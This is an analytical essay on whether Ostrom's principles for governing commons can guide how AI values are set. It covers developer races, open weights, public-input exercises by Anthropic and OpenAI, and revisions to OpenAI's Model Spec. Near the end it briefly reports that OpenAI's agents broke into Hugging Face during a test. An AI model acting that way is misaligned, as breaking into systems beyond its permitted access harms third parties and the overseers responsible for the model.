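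In the earlier example of a group of five, a cheater would gain 0.4 and risk losing 18, so a detection rate of a little over 2% was enough to deter cheating. Now suppose the members are AI developers, and each believes that every round has a 30% chance that someone will win for good and end cooperation. Future cooperation is then worth only about 3.4 to each of them, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises to about 12%.

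That would still be manageable. The greater difficulty is that breaking the rule may help a developer win. If winning is worth 100 and a violation raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, the developer gains 5 on average, in addition to the 0.4. The total of 5.4 is more than the 3.4 it stands to lose, so it would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught.

A fine of 20 would deter it again if the chance of detection exceeded 27%. This supports having a law, but only if the winner would have to pay the fine. A company or country with a decisive lead might be able to ignore it.

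Believing in such a lead is enough to change developers' incentives, and some influential people seem to believe in it. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei wants to slow down but insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to IBTimes Australia, Anthropic's timeline puts the start of AI self-improvement in early 2027. Self-improvement is the most common explanation of how a small lead could become permanent.

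The record so far gives some reason to doubt that a company could gain a permanent lead by cheating. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, then every lead up to now has been temporary, and a company that cheated to get ahead would soon have had to deal with the others again. But self-improving AI might change this, so past leads don't show whether future ones will also be temporary.

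Hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. UA.News treats this as a rival plan. The limits could also make the other promises easier to keep, because winning the race would be less valuable if every developer obeyed the limits. But a developer would need good evidence that the others were obeying them before it gave up its own chance to win.

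### Open weights and the edge of the group

Even a perfect agreement among the leading developers would cover only their own models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, some of which publish their models' parameters.

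Open-weight releases blur the boundary of the group. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that, by its own account, came close to the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the accompanying documents, though the company may have run some without saying so. Users can easily remove any restrictions on such a model, and nobody can recall it once it is released. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, turned out after its release to be capable of producing sexual images of children. Its hosts eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

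The fishers of Mawelle couldn't keep new nets out, but each net still had to take its turn on the same beach. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it never has to meet the companies whose agreement he is undermining, so he has no reputation or future dealings with them to protect.

Suppose all the leading developers agree in January that their models will refuse to help with a newly possible kind of cyberattack. If models without that restriction lag four months behind, anyone can have a comparable one in May. The agreement still gives people four months to repair vulnerable software, which may be very useful. The delay is probably much less useful against biological weapons, since nobody can make human bodies less vulnerable in that time.

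The lag matters less for total-effort questions such as flattery, as long as most people keep using the closed models. A group boundary that outsiders can cross therefore defeats some agreements about values but only slightly weakens others.

Governments could try to draw the boundary around computing power instead. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises research describing computing power as the easiest part of AI to govern, because only a few companies make the advanced chips, which can be detected, counted and withheld. Controlling chips might limit who can train a frontier model from scratch, but it would do little to stop people from changing the values of a model that somebody else has already published, because that takes far less computing power.

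### The people who live with the rules

Users of AI models meet almost none of the conditions that developers partly meet. Almost anyone can become a user, and ChatGPT has 1.2 billion of them each week, far too many for each to speak at a meeting. Models also affect people who never use them, for example when a neighbour takes a model's advice or an employer uses one to choose whom to interview.

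Each user deals repeatedly with the company but not with other users, and sees only their own conversations. If a model starts to flatter people in 5% of its replies instead of 1%, someone who reads 20 replies a week will get an average of one flattering reply a week instead of one every five weeks. They probably won't notice, and if they do, they can't tell whether it happens to everyone. Researchers can find out by pooling many conversations, but users then depend on people they did not choose.

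Users also lack the role in changing the rules that Ostrom's third principle would give them. They can comment on some developers' rules, but the developers decide. Garrido-Merchán thinks this principle most clearly distinguishes a commons from a company, whose owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which applies a statute. By that standard, a billion people using the same model are customers. They can't vote on the rules, though they can leave, and the threat of losing them may influence a developer.

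Some AI projects do give their participants more say, and Garrido-Merchán's paper tries to map them. He divides AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, shared knowledge such as tests and software, and energy. For each layer, he rates how developed existing institutions are on each of Ostrom's eight principles, using a four-point scale. Graduated sanctions rate lowest among the principles, and energy rates lowest among the layers.

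Hospitals that train a model together show why the lack of milder sanctions matters. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and shares only the resulting changes to the model, not the records. If one hospital sends corrupted changes, the others can expel it but do little else. With ten hospitals of equal size, expelling one would remove a tenth of the patients' records from the training, so the others may tolerate a good deal of carelessness first. A small penalty for a first offence would be much easier to use.

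Public computing schemes have a different gap, in that they can give many people access to AI without giving them authority over it. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and the EuroHPC supercomputers in Europe give researchers and companies access to machines they could not afford. EuroHPC even has national centres within a European body, much like Ostrom's nested institutions. But Garrido-Merchán finds that neither scheme is yet governed by its users. In the American scheme, officials decide who is eligible and how much time each project gets, which may be a fair way to distribute a scarce public resource.

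Other arrangements allow more participation but have less power. Members of a data cooperative can vote on how it uses their data, but the cooperative usually lacks the computing power to train a large model. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, is the most encouraging case. An open collaboration of researchers built it on a public supercomputer in France and published its parameters, and Garrido-Merchán rates it as strong on collective choice. But only the people who built it had a say, and it never had nearly as many users as ChatGPT.

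Garrido-Merchán calls his ratings "a map, not a measurement". He made them himself, with no independent scoring, and they cover shared projects more than the closed companies that most people depend on. The two gaps he identifies are still believable because they follow from how the institutions work. The lack of small penalties also affects ordinary users, who can only stay or leave if they dislike a change in a model's values, much as the hospitals can only keep or expel a member.

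Users could impose a milder penalty by acting together. If a million subscribers paying $20 a month cancelled for one month, the developer would lose $20 million and could win them back by reversing the change. But each subscriber would lose a month's use of the model while adding only a millionth of the pressure, and someone would first have to persuade a million strangers that they shared an objection.

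## Can local knowledge guide the values of a model used worldwide?

A subscriber knows how a model behaves in her own language, job or town, though she may not know whether a million others share her objection to it. The fishers and irrigators Ostrom studied used that kind of local knowledge to write their rules. If AI users could do the same, they might improve a model's values even though they lack most of the other advantages villagers have.

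### What local knowledge did in the commons

The fishers of Alanya knew which way the fish migrated and how far apart the nets had to be. A distant official could have ordered a rota, but probably wouldn't have known to reverse its direction in January. The engineers who replaced the farmers' canals at Chiregad lacked this kind of knowledge, and farm output fell.

Users also knew each other, which helped them judge whether to believe an excuse and what penalty the neighbours would accept as fair. The people with this knowledge could change the rules and had to live with the results. The fishers at Alanya took more than ten years to get their rota right, so a survey in the first year would have missed most of what they later learned.

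### What AI users know that developers don't

The closest equivalent for AI is probably knowledge of local norms. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, point out that people in some places value bluntness as honesty, while people elsewhere expect tact and attention to rank. People also disagree about whether a fair division gives everyone an equal share or follows need, effort or social position. A model that helps a family divide an inheritance could offend them badly by assuming the wrong idea of fairness.

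Professional standards may be easier to use worldwide than village customs, because teachers in different countries, for example, share at least some of them. Laukkonen and colleagues summarise an argument by Zhi-Xuan and others that people who rank a model's answers during training are judging whether the answers suit the role of an assistant, rather than reporting what they personally want. On this view, developers should hold an AI tutor to the standards of good teaching and an AI mediator to those of fair procedure, and teachers and mediators should help to write those standards.

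Local people may also notice harms that a distant developer would miss, such as an insult understood only in one region. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a project that paid native speakers of eight languages to write 900 harmful prompts, covering local and global harms. The project could use the speakers' knowledge without asking them to agree on a theory of ethics.

However, some harms, such as a slight bias towards one political party, show up only when someone compares many conversations, which a developer can do but a single user can't. The fishers at Alanya, by contrast, could see nearly everything that mattered. Setting a model's values therefore requires both users' local knowledge and what developers learn from comparing conversations.

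### A patchwork instead of a single ethics

Leibo and colleagues make the fullest case for using local knowledge. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think researchers can likewise drop the convergence assumption and still have a workable theory of AI safety. They also doubt that the assumption is true, because some moral disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think.

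They therefore want AI developers to ask how people who disagree can live together, and they propose four principles.

The first is contextual grounding, which means telling a model where it is, whom it is talking to and what job it is doing. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support. A developer that can't tell the two settings apart must choose a default bland enough for the stricter one. Suppose 60% of users want blunt advice and 40% want tactful advice. A single default suits at most 60% of them, but a model that correctly identifies what a user wants nine times out of ten suits 90%. This would require personal data, so Leibo and colleagues also call for strong privacy protections.

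Under community customization, groups shape the norms of the models they use, within limits set by the wider society. Continual adaptation means models keep learning from approval and disapproval after release, as people do. Under polycentric governance, the company that trains the underlying model would keep the basic safety rules, while app developers and others adapted the rest.

Leibo and colleagues use Ostrom's theory more than her evidence. They cite her 1990 book when discussing monitoring, sanctions and how communities enforce their own norms. They cite her later work for the claims that institutions let people cooperate despite disagreeing, and that spreading power over several centres makes a society more stable. But they don't discuss the fisheries or canals she studied, or check whether AI users meet the conditions that helped the communities there succeed.

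The proposal by Leibo and colleagues partly solves the problem of scale. If each community can adjust its own comedy assistant, nobody has to find a sense of humour that suits the whole world. But somebody still has to set the basic safety rules and decide how much each community may change. The proposal relies on courts, legislatures and negotiation to settle conflicts between communities, and these are much weaker between countries. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide safety effort would be hard to start and would suffer from free riding.

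The argument for local values goes further than it needs to if it also drops the assumption that people will converge on what we ordinarily call facts. Ostrom's groundwater cases suggest that agreement on facts matters a great deal. Users around Los Angeles negotiated from the same official figures, while residents of the Mojave region couldn't even agree whether some basins were short of water. Similarly, communities that disagree about what a model should say about religion still have to agree on what it did say before they can enforce any rule about it.

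### Letting communities build their own layer

Laukkonen and colleagues adopt the same four principles and describe institutions that might carry them out. They argue that knowledge about a good life is so dispersed that any central attempt to define one "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism", though they think safety rules could tolerate more central control. "Inevitably" is too strong, since a developer could choose a modest default and let people change it. But a few engineers plausibly know too little about other people's lives to choose well for all of them.

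One suggestion is that a professional body, a local community or an assembly chosen by lot could write its norms into an "alignment wrapper", a layer that adjusts a general model. Members who disliked the result could leave or make their own version. Wrappers could also be sold in a market, where a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Online communities could have councils that decide how strict their AI agents should be. Governments would set broad goals and license private regulators to check whether models met them.

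Some of the technology for this exists. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a system by Feng and others that connects a large general model to small ones, each representing a particular culture or viewpoint. Developers can add a small model for another community without retraining the large one.

They mainly take from Ostrom the idea of overlapping centres of authority. They are more specific than Leibo and colleagues about what each centre would do. But they recognise that few such arrangements have been tried at scale, so their claim that these would work better than central control is a prediction.

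Exit would at least be easier here than in Tiebout's cities, because users would only have to change a setting, not move house. But a small language community may not have the money or skill to build a wrapper. Some people would also have to use a wrapper that someone else chose. A parent could buy the package they want, one that teaches their child nothing about other religions, without the child having any say. The same could happen between an employer and its staff.

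### People must agree on what the canal is for

Irrigators often disagreed about how much water each should get, but they all wanted the canal to carry water. People who disagree about an AI model's values may not share any such aim. If one community thinks a model should encourage people to leave unhappy marriages and another thinks it should encourage them to stay, moving the model toward one view makes it worse for the community that holds the other.

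Local knowledge helps much less with disagreements about values than with disagreements about how to reach a shared goal. A farmer who knows the soil can show his neighbours that a new rota would waste less water, and they have reason to listen because they want that too. Someone who knows a community's marriage customs can explain them to outsiders and still not persuade them that a model should follow those customs.

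The contrast is only partial, because farmers also had to decide what was fair. At Valencia, a farmer's right to water normally depended on his land, but in a severe drought the needs of the crops came first. Still, most people could understand why keeping crops alive mattered.

Customization avoids the conflict if each community cares mainly about its own model. Suppose two communities each gain 10 when their own model expresses their values, and each loses 3 because it dislikes what the other's model says. Each is then 7 better off than with a bland model worth 0 to both. But if each loses 12 instead, each ends up at −2, and both would prefer the bland model. The loss could easily be that large if each community's model told its children that the other community had started a war. Differences in how formally the models address people are unlikely to cause so large a loss.

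### Values are not used up

Fish that one boat catches are gone for the next, but one person's use of an honest model doesn't make it less honest with anyone else. Mawelle's fishers needed to keep newcomers out, whereas another million users wouldn't use up a model's behaviour rules. Findings about how to limit what people take, such as quotas or a cap on the number of nets, therefore have little direct application to values.

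Other findings still apply, because people can free ride on rule-making and monitoring even when the shared resource can't be used up. If a volunteer spends a month documenting that a model gives bad advice in Swahili, every Swahili speaker benefits from the correction, including those who did nothing. Bad models might also deplete a shared resource, such as public trust. If so, a flattering model would be more like pollution than overfishing, because it would do harm by adding something bad rather than by taking too much.

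Choosing a default still involves a kind of scarcity. Two farmers can split a hundred litres of water, but a model with only one default can't both give an opinion and withhold it. Customization makes the choice divisible too, except for rules that must be the same everywhere, such as a refusal to help with biological weapons.

### Could institutions manage the disagreement anyway?

Leibo and colleagues answer the point about the canal by arguing that societies hold together through institutions that manage conflict, and that these institutions can work without shared values. Someone may accept a judge's unfavourable ruling because the process was fair. Others comply because the state would force them to, because they benefit from the system, or because the system has always been there. Ostrom's institutions did manage conflict. Alanya's rota replaced sometimes violent competition, and Valencia's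 court settled disputes in public.

But the farmer who lost at Valencia still needed the canal and would be back for water at his next turn. Successes are harder to find among Ostrom's cases when the parties wanted different things from the resource. The closest case is Bodrum, where the six groups included both fishers and people who ran charter boats for tourists, and it failed. That failure has several possible explanations, so it doesn't prove that institutions can't handle such conflicts. Courts and parliaments handle them all the time, but then the support for the reply comes from institutions backed by a state, not from fisheries.

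*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) provides some evidence about what makes people accept a collective decision. People took part in different versions of a decision process, and those who could neither express themselves nor see how the votes added up found the process hollow. Participants wanted to know who had voted and how, and why a proposal had passed or failed. But one said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". A fair process can help, but it may not satisfy people who think the result is seriously wrong.

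### Anthropic's public constitution

Developers have made a few attempts to collect views from outside their companies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a sample of Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, this produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

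The 1,002 participants were representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The researchers started with 21 example statements of their own. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before they could add any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

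Some of these decisions mattered. For example, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the model's principles would not have given it the means to report anything. This technical reason was sensible, but removing the statement meant that the public never got to decide a question about values.

To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. This protects minorities better than a simple count. If 95% of a group of 900 people agree with a statement but only 20% of a group of 100 do, overall support is 87.5%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.19.

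The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This made the effective cutoff 0.723, so each statement needed about 85% agreement if support was equal in both groups. With ten groups and the same cutoff, it would have needed about 97% in each. A worldwide version would probably have more groups, so it would have to lower the cutoff or keep only the least controversial principles.

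This method is also bad at finding local knowledge, which is often useful because most people don't have it. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 participants know about a harm that nobody else has heard of. If they all vote for a rule against it and everybody else answers "unsure", the rule's score is close to zero, because the method is designed to find what people already agree on.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. It tended to reframe contentious subjects positively where Anthropic's model refused. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles.

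The exercise had little effect on the models people used. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had added one principle from it, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. For its much longer 2026 constitution, the company consulted outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

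*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also objects that principles most participants chose would govern the model even for users who rejected them. The resource users Ostrom studied had to obey rules they had voted against too, but they usually had a vote, unlike a user in Kenya whose model follows principles that a thousand Americans chose.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants didn't read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

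OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the larger differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Model Spec matched public opinion. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which might explain some of the agreement.

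According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI adopted some changes, including a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting, and erotica for consenting adults, which it put off for more research.

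The refusal on political targeting was probably right. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a tailored political message can look harmless on its own but not when someone sends ten million of them. The messages may harm people other than the users who requested them, much like the farmers downstream of the herdsmen. So giving users more power over the rules wouldn't always improve the rules.

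In January 2026 OpenAI released more of the data from the survey. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria that participants rated or wrote for 986 prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The full dataset keeps both, while a shorter version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

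This preserves disagreement better than a single average does, but it still isn't designed to find people with relevant knowledge. Each prompt had about 17 participants on average, and probably few if any of those who saw the question about Senegal knew its countryside first-hand. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. The full version's scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by one person counts half as much as an equally well-rated one from 16 people. This gives a lone expert generous weight, but it does the same for someone who is confidently wrong.

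Hitzig and colleagues checked the criteria with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. So the scores predict a group's average opinion better than they predict an individual's, which is a problem if the aim is to serve people whose views are unusual.

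*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) goes further and calls the consensus behind a single aligned model an illusion. That seems too sweeping, because participants in both exercises agreed on so much. The claim fits contested subjects better, where the choice of values matters most.

### Is being consulted the same as making the rules?

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes collective control from alignment. A model could match public opinion closely without the public controlling it. Judging control requires asking who takes part, which decisions they can affect, and how their input changes the outcome.

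| | Valencia's farmers | Anthropic's exercise | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The farmers on a canal | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they did | Elected the officials who ran the canal and judged disputes | Proposed and voted on principles | Ranked answers and wrote criteria |
| Who had the final say | The farmers and their elected officials | The researchers, then Anthropic | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

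By this test, neither exercise gave people the power that the resource users Ostrom studied had. The companies chose the participants and the method, and could ignore the result. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of its hierarchy of rules, so the public has the least influence over the most important ones. Anthropic itself writes the constitution that it calls the final authority on how Claude should behave.

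*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on both technologies, concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. It finds no strong incentive for them to give up control. Laukkonen and colleagues are more positive, and describe these democratic exercises as the clearest existing routes from public deliberation to a model's behaviour. Both views can be right, because the exercises can give the public a way to influence a model even if that influence is very small.

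Consultation still helps developers make fewer mistakes out of ignorance. A company could turn it into rule-making by letting a standing panel of users decide a limited set of questions, such as how a model discusses divorce. The company would promise to follow the panel's decisions unless an independent body found that they would harm outsiders. The panel could see how its rules worked and change them the next year, as the fishers of Alanya did.

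## Can self-governance keep up with fast-changing technology?

Trial and error works only if people have time to try a rule, see what it does, and change it while what they saw still applies. The fishers of Alanya needed more than ten years to get their rota right, but the fish kept migrating along the same coast in the same months, so the fishers could use one season's mistakes to fix the next season's rota. This need for stable conditions is why Ostrom and colleagues counted accelerating change among the difficulties of global commons. A panel that revised its rules once a year would learn from experience only if next year's AI model behaved much like this year's.

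Damage also builds up while people are agreeing on a rule. Suppose a village needs four years to notice that a stock is shrinking, agree on a limit and enforce it. If the stock shrinks by 5% a year, 81% of it is left when the limit takes effect. If it shrinks by 35% a year, only 18% is left after the same four years.

### The sea urchins of Maine

Fikret Berkes, who had earlier studied Alanya, argued with Hughes and 13 other researchers in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (2006) that fishing can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. Sea urchins were one of their examples. Japanese sushi restaurants serve the roe, and when Japan's own urchins ran short, buyers turned to other countries. One coast after another went through a boom and a collapse. Divers in Maine had taken few urchins before the late 1980s. Their catch reached roughly 40 million pounds in 1993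 and has since fallen by more than 90%.

The term "roving bandits" comes from Mancur Olson. A bandit who stays in one place has a reason to leave his victims something to live on, because he will want to rob them again, but a roving bandit has no such reason. Mobile buyers likewise lose little when a stock collapses, since they can buy from the next coast. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* adds that the damage grows as people get better at harvesting and transporting the catch.

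Maine had institutions for managing fisheries but still failed with urchins. Its lobster fishery is a well-known success, in which groups of fishers defend local territories and the state sets broader rules. The state also tried to manage urchins jointly with harvesters. It stopped issuing new licences in 1994 and later set up an advisory council that included harvesters, but the catch had already peaked. Speed was one difference between the two fisheries, but the lobster fishers also had generations of custom behind them.

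The failure was also hard to reverse. Once the urchins were gone, the seaweed they used to eat grew back and sheltered crabs, which ate the young urchins. The urchins therefore wouldn't return even if divers stopped fishing.

The blog post *Marine resources and property rights* (2006) quotes the *Science* article by Berkes and colleagues, which advises that restraints must be in place "before the resource is at risk", because a small stock may vanish before anyone notices a problem. This advice is sound but awkward, since people would have to write rules before they have any experience to learn from. Berkes and colleagues also wanted institutions with broad authority and a global perspective. A later article, *Linkages and multilevel systems for matching governance and ecology* (2010), recommends giving fishers rights to particular areas and building institutions at several levels that can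 learn. Fishers still have an important role under this approach, because they are often the first to detect environmental change.

### Wikis and game servers

Online communities ought to keep up better than fisheries, because they can change a rule in minutes and see the effect the same day. They also keep detailed records, so researchers can compare thousands of them.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, used such records from 683 wikis, websites that their readers can edit. They tested the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that democratic organisations fall under the control of a few people as they grow. They measured whether a wiki kept appointing new administrators, how active existing administrators were on the community's policy pages, and how often those administrators undid the work of experienced contributors. They found that control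 tended to concentrate as the communities grew.

A community may be able to resist the tendency toward oligarchy. *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* traces how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources developed and finds many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. But it follows one policy on one unusually successful site, so it's weak evidence about the average wiki. Concentrated control may have an advantage when conditions change quickly, since three administrators can agree on a new rule sooner than 3,000 contributors.

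Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, studied 5,216 amateur servers for the video game Minecraft. Each server began with almost no rules and one administrator, who made all the decisions and paid the bills. Players could vandalise each other's buildings, and even a few players could overload the computer. Administrators dealt with these problems by installing plugins, small programs that ban offenders, record who changed what, or give players private storage. The plugins came from a shared catalogue, so a new administrator could install in an afternoon tools that others had taken years to develop.

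Frey and Sumner measured a server's success by how many players returned at least once a week for four weeks, relative to the number the administrator had planned for. Administrators who planned for more players installed more rules. Among these larger servers, those with more rules tended to be more successful, as did those with rules to protect the computer's limited resources. The larger servers also relied more on rules that strengthened the administrator, but those rules had no significant link to success. The results therefore give little support to Frey and Sumner's suggestion that players prefer a strong administrator, which they based on how easily players could have gone elsewhere. The study also can't rule out that popular servers acquire rules because they are popular.

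Good rules could spread quickly among the servers Frey and Sumner studied, partly because bad ones failed quickly and a failure did little harm. The median server lasted eight weeks, even after they excluded about 70,000 that did not survive for a month, and fewer than 5% of administrators built up a core group of more than four players. When a server failed, its players logged in somewhere else, often with the same friends. A developer whose model has a billion weekly users can't learn this way, because each of its failures would affect too many people.

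A newer study suggests that the pattern extends beyond Minecraft. *Governing Online Goods* (Frey et al., 2022) compared the written rules of 80,000 communities on Minecraft, Reddit and World of Warcraft. Older, larger and more active communities generally had more elaborate rules, and on all three platforms they preferred mild norms to strict requirements. This shows that many separate communities can arrive at similar solutions, but not how quickly they would react to a new kind of problem.

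In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, English Wikipedia's editors agreed to let administrators skip the usual discussion when deleting articles with obvious signs of unchecked AI writing, such as nonexistent references. Earlier attempts at a fuller policy had failed to win enough agreement. Yet in June 2025, editors took only days to make the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, halt a trial of AI-written summaries. So a self-governing community can reject a change quickly but still be slow to agree on a policy of its own.

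### Internet standards

Internet standards are probably the best example of worldwide self-governance that has lasted while the technology changed. Since 1986, engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) have written many of the rules computers use to exchange data. Anyone may take part. Groups do not hold formal votes. Instead, the chair judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning it has dealt with the objections even if some people still disagree. No one has to use the resulting standards. Before a proposal can reach the highest grade of standard, at least two independent versions must work together in practice, so the engineers get feedback before they treat the rule as settled.

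Setting a standard can be reasonably quick when one company can test an idea by itself. In 2009 Google announced a faster way to load web pages. It controlled both a browser and some very popular websites, so it could try the method on a large scale and show others the results. The IETF published a standard based on it in 2015. Google's early start also gave it a lot of influence over the standard's content.

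The slowest change has been the replacement of the internet's address system. By the early 1990s engineers could see that addresses would run out, and in 1995, well before they did, the engineers published a new system with far more of them. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connected through it. The engineers had no way to make networks adopt the new system, and a network that switched early had to pay for the change and still support the old system until everyone else had switched.

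The IETF has also avoided some decisions about values. In 2000 it declined to consider governments' wiretapping requirements when writing standards, partly because wiretapping laws differ between countries and it thought it was the wrong body to deal with those differences. But in 2014, less than a year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, it declared that mass monitoring was an attack that its standards should resist. Most of the engineers could agree on that and treat it as a technical problem. A similar body might well standardise how AI developers test for flattery, but the IETF's record gives much less reason to expect such a body to decide what a model should tell people about divorce.

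### How fast do AI models change?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's general index of AI capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. At that rate, the leader would change about seven times during a year spent gathering evidence about the leading model.

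That overstates the difficulty somewhat. The index measures what models can do rather than which values they express, and The Decoder notes that the lead now changes more often but by smaller margins. Some of these changes may be noise. In Epoch AI's table, two models released on 5 February 2026 score 155.55 and 155.85, with margins of error of several points.

How much each change affects what people have learned matters more than how fast the changes come. If a finding about one model has a 98% chance of still holding for the next, it has about an 87% chance of still holding after seven changes. If the chance is 90% each time, that falls to about 48%. A finding about how people react to flattery is probably closer to the first case, because people change slowly. A finding about which training method prevents flattery could easily be closer to the second.

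How long people can use a model is a more direct measure than how long it stays at the top. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model. Teenagers in a year-long study of GPT-5.1's effects would have lost access to the model in ChatGPT after four months.

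Some feedback does arrive in time. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. That April, after users complained and posted examples, it had taken only a few days to start withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively. Faster monitoring helps with faults like these, which are visible in single conversations. It hardly helps if a model gradually makes people lonelier, because no single conversation will show the harm, and researchers may need months or years to separate the model's effect from everything else in people's lives.

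### How developers revise their rules

OpenAI has changed its Model Spec a great deal since the first version in 2024. The document had grown from 10 pages to 63 by February 2025, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*. OpenAI announced four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another in October 2026.

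| Revision | Weeks since the one before | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | – | Rules for models that act in the world; some changes from public input |
| 27 October 2025 | 6 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | 7 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | 35 | More on teenagers; a section on the model's limits; some outdated guidance removed |
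| 29 October 2026 | 10 | Five core values; most guidance on style removed |

The average gap between revisions is about 15 weeks, which is very short by the standards of legislation but roughly twice the median time a leading model stays in the lead. The revisions also did not keep pace with the models. During the 35-week gap, OpenAI released GPT-5.3, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, although it says it usually aims the Model Spec at a point between the present and three months ahead.

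A detailed rule can outlive the technology it was meant for. OpenAI's Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that its newer models learned to do this without the advice. In August, it removed guidance for models that predated its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. It had released the first reasoning model almost two years earlier. Unnecessary instructions like this probably do little harm, but a safety rule written for a model that could only talk would be more dangerous once the model could also send emails and delete files.

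Most of the revisions came after new products or problems had appeared. OpenAI says the usual reasons for a revision are public feedback, faults found in testing, policy changes, and new capabilities. For the September 2025 revision, it also had the results of the survey of about 1,000 people, which it had published 16 days earlier. Training sometimes comes before the written rules. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, with advice from mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress. It added its expanded guidance on the subject to the Model Spec more than three weeks later.

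One change shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a revision is an improvement. In September 2025 OpenAI added the principle that a model acting on someone's behalf should control side effects, for example by preferring actions it can undo. In October 2026 it lowered the authority of that principle so that users can explicitly override it. A few months earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Scrutiny of AI alignment grew after OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

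The October revision loosened some guidance, but Infobae reports that OpenAI also made its instructions about authorisation clearer and added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the lower status of the side-effects principle but reports an AI model's opinion that the change matters little in practice. He finds the new version similar to the old one overall, with the most serious prohibitions unchanged. However, the reasons Infobae reports for the revision are arguments about how a model ought to behave. Finding out whether the new wording made harmful side effects rarer would require test results for both versions.

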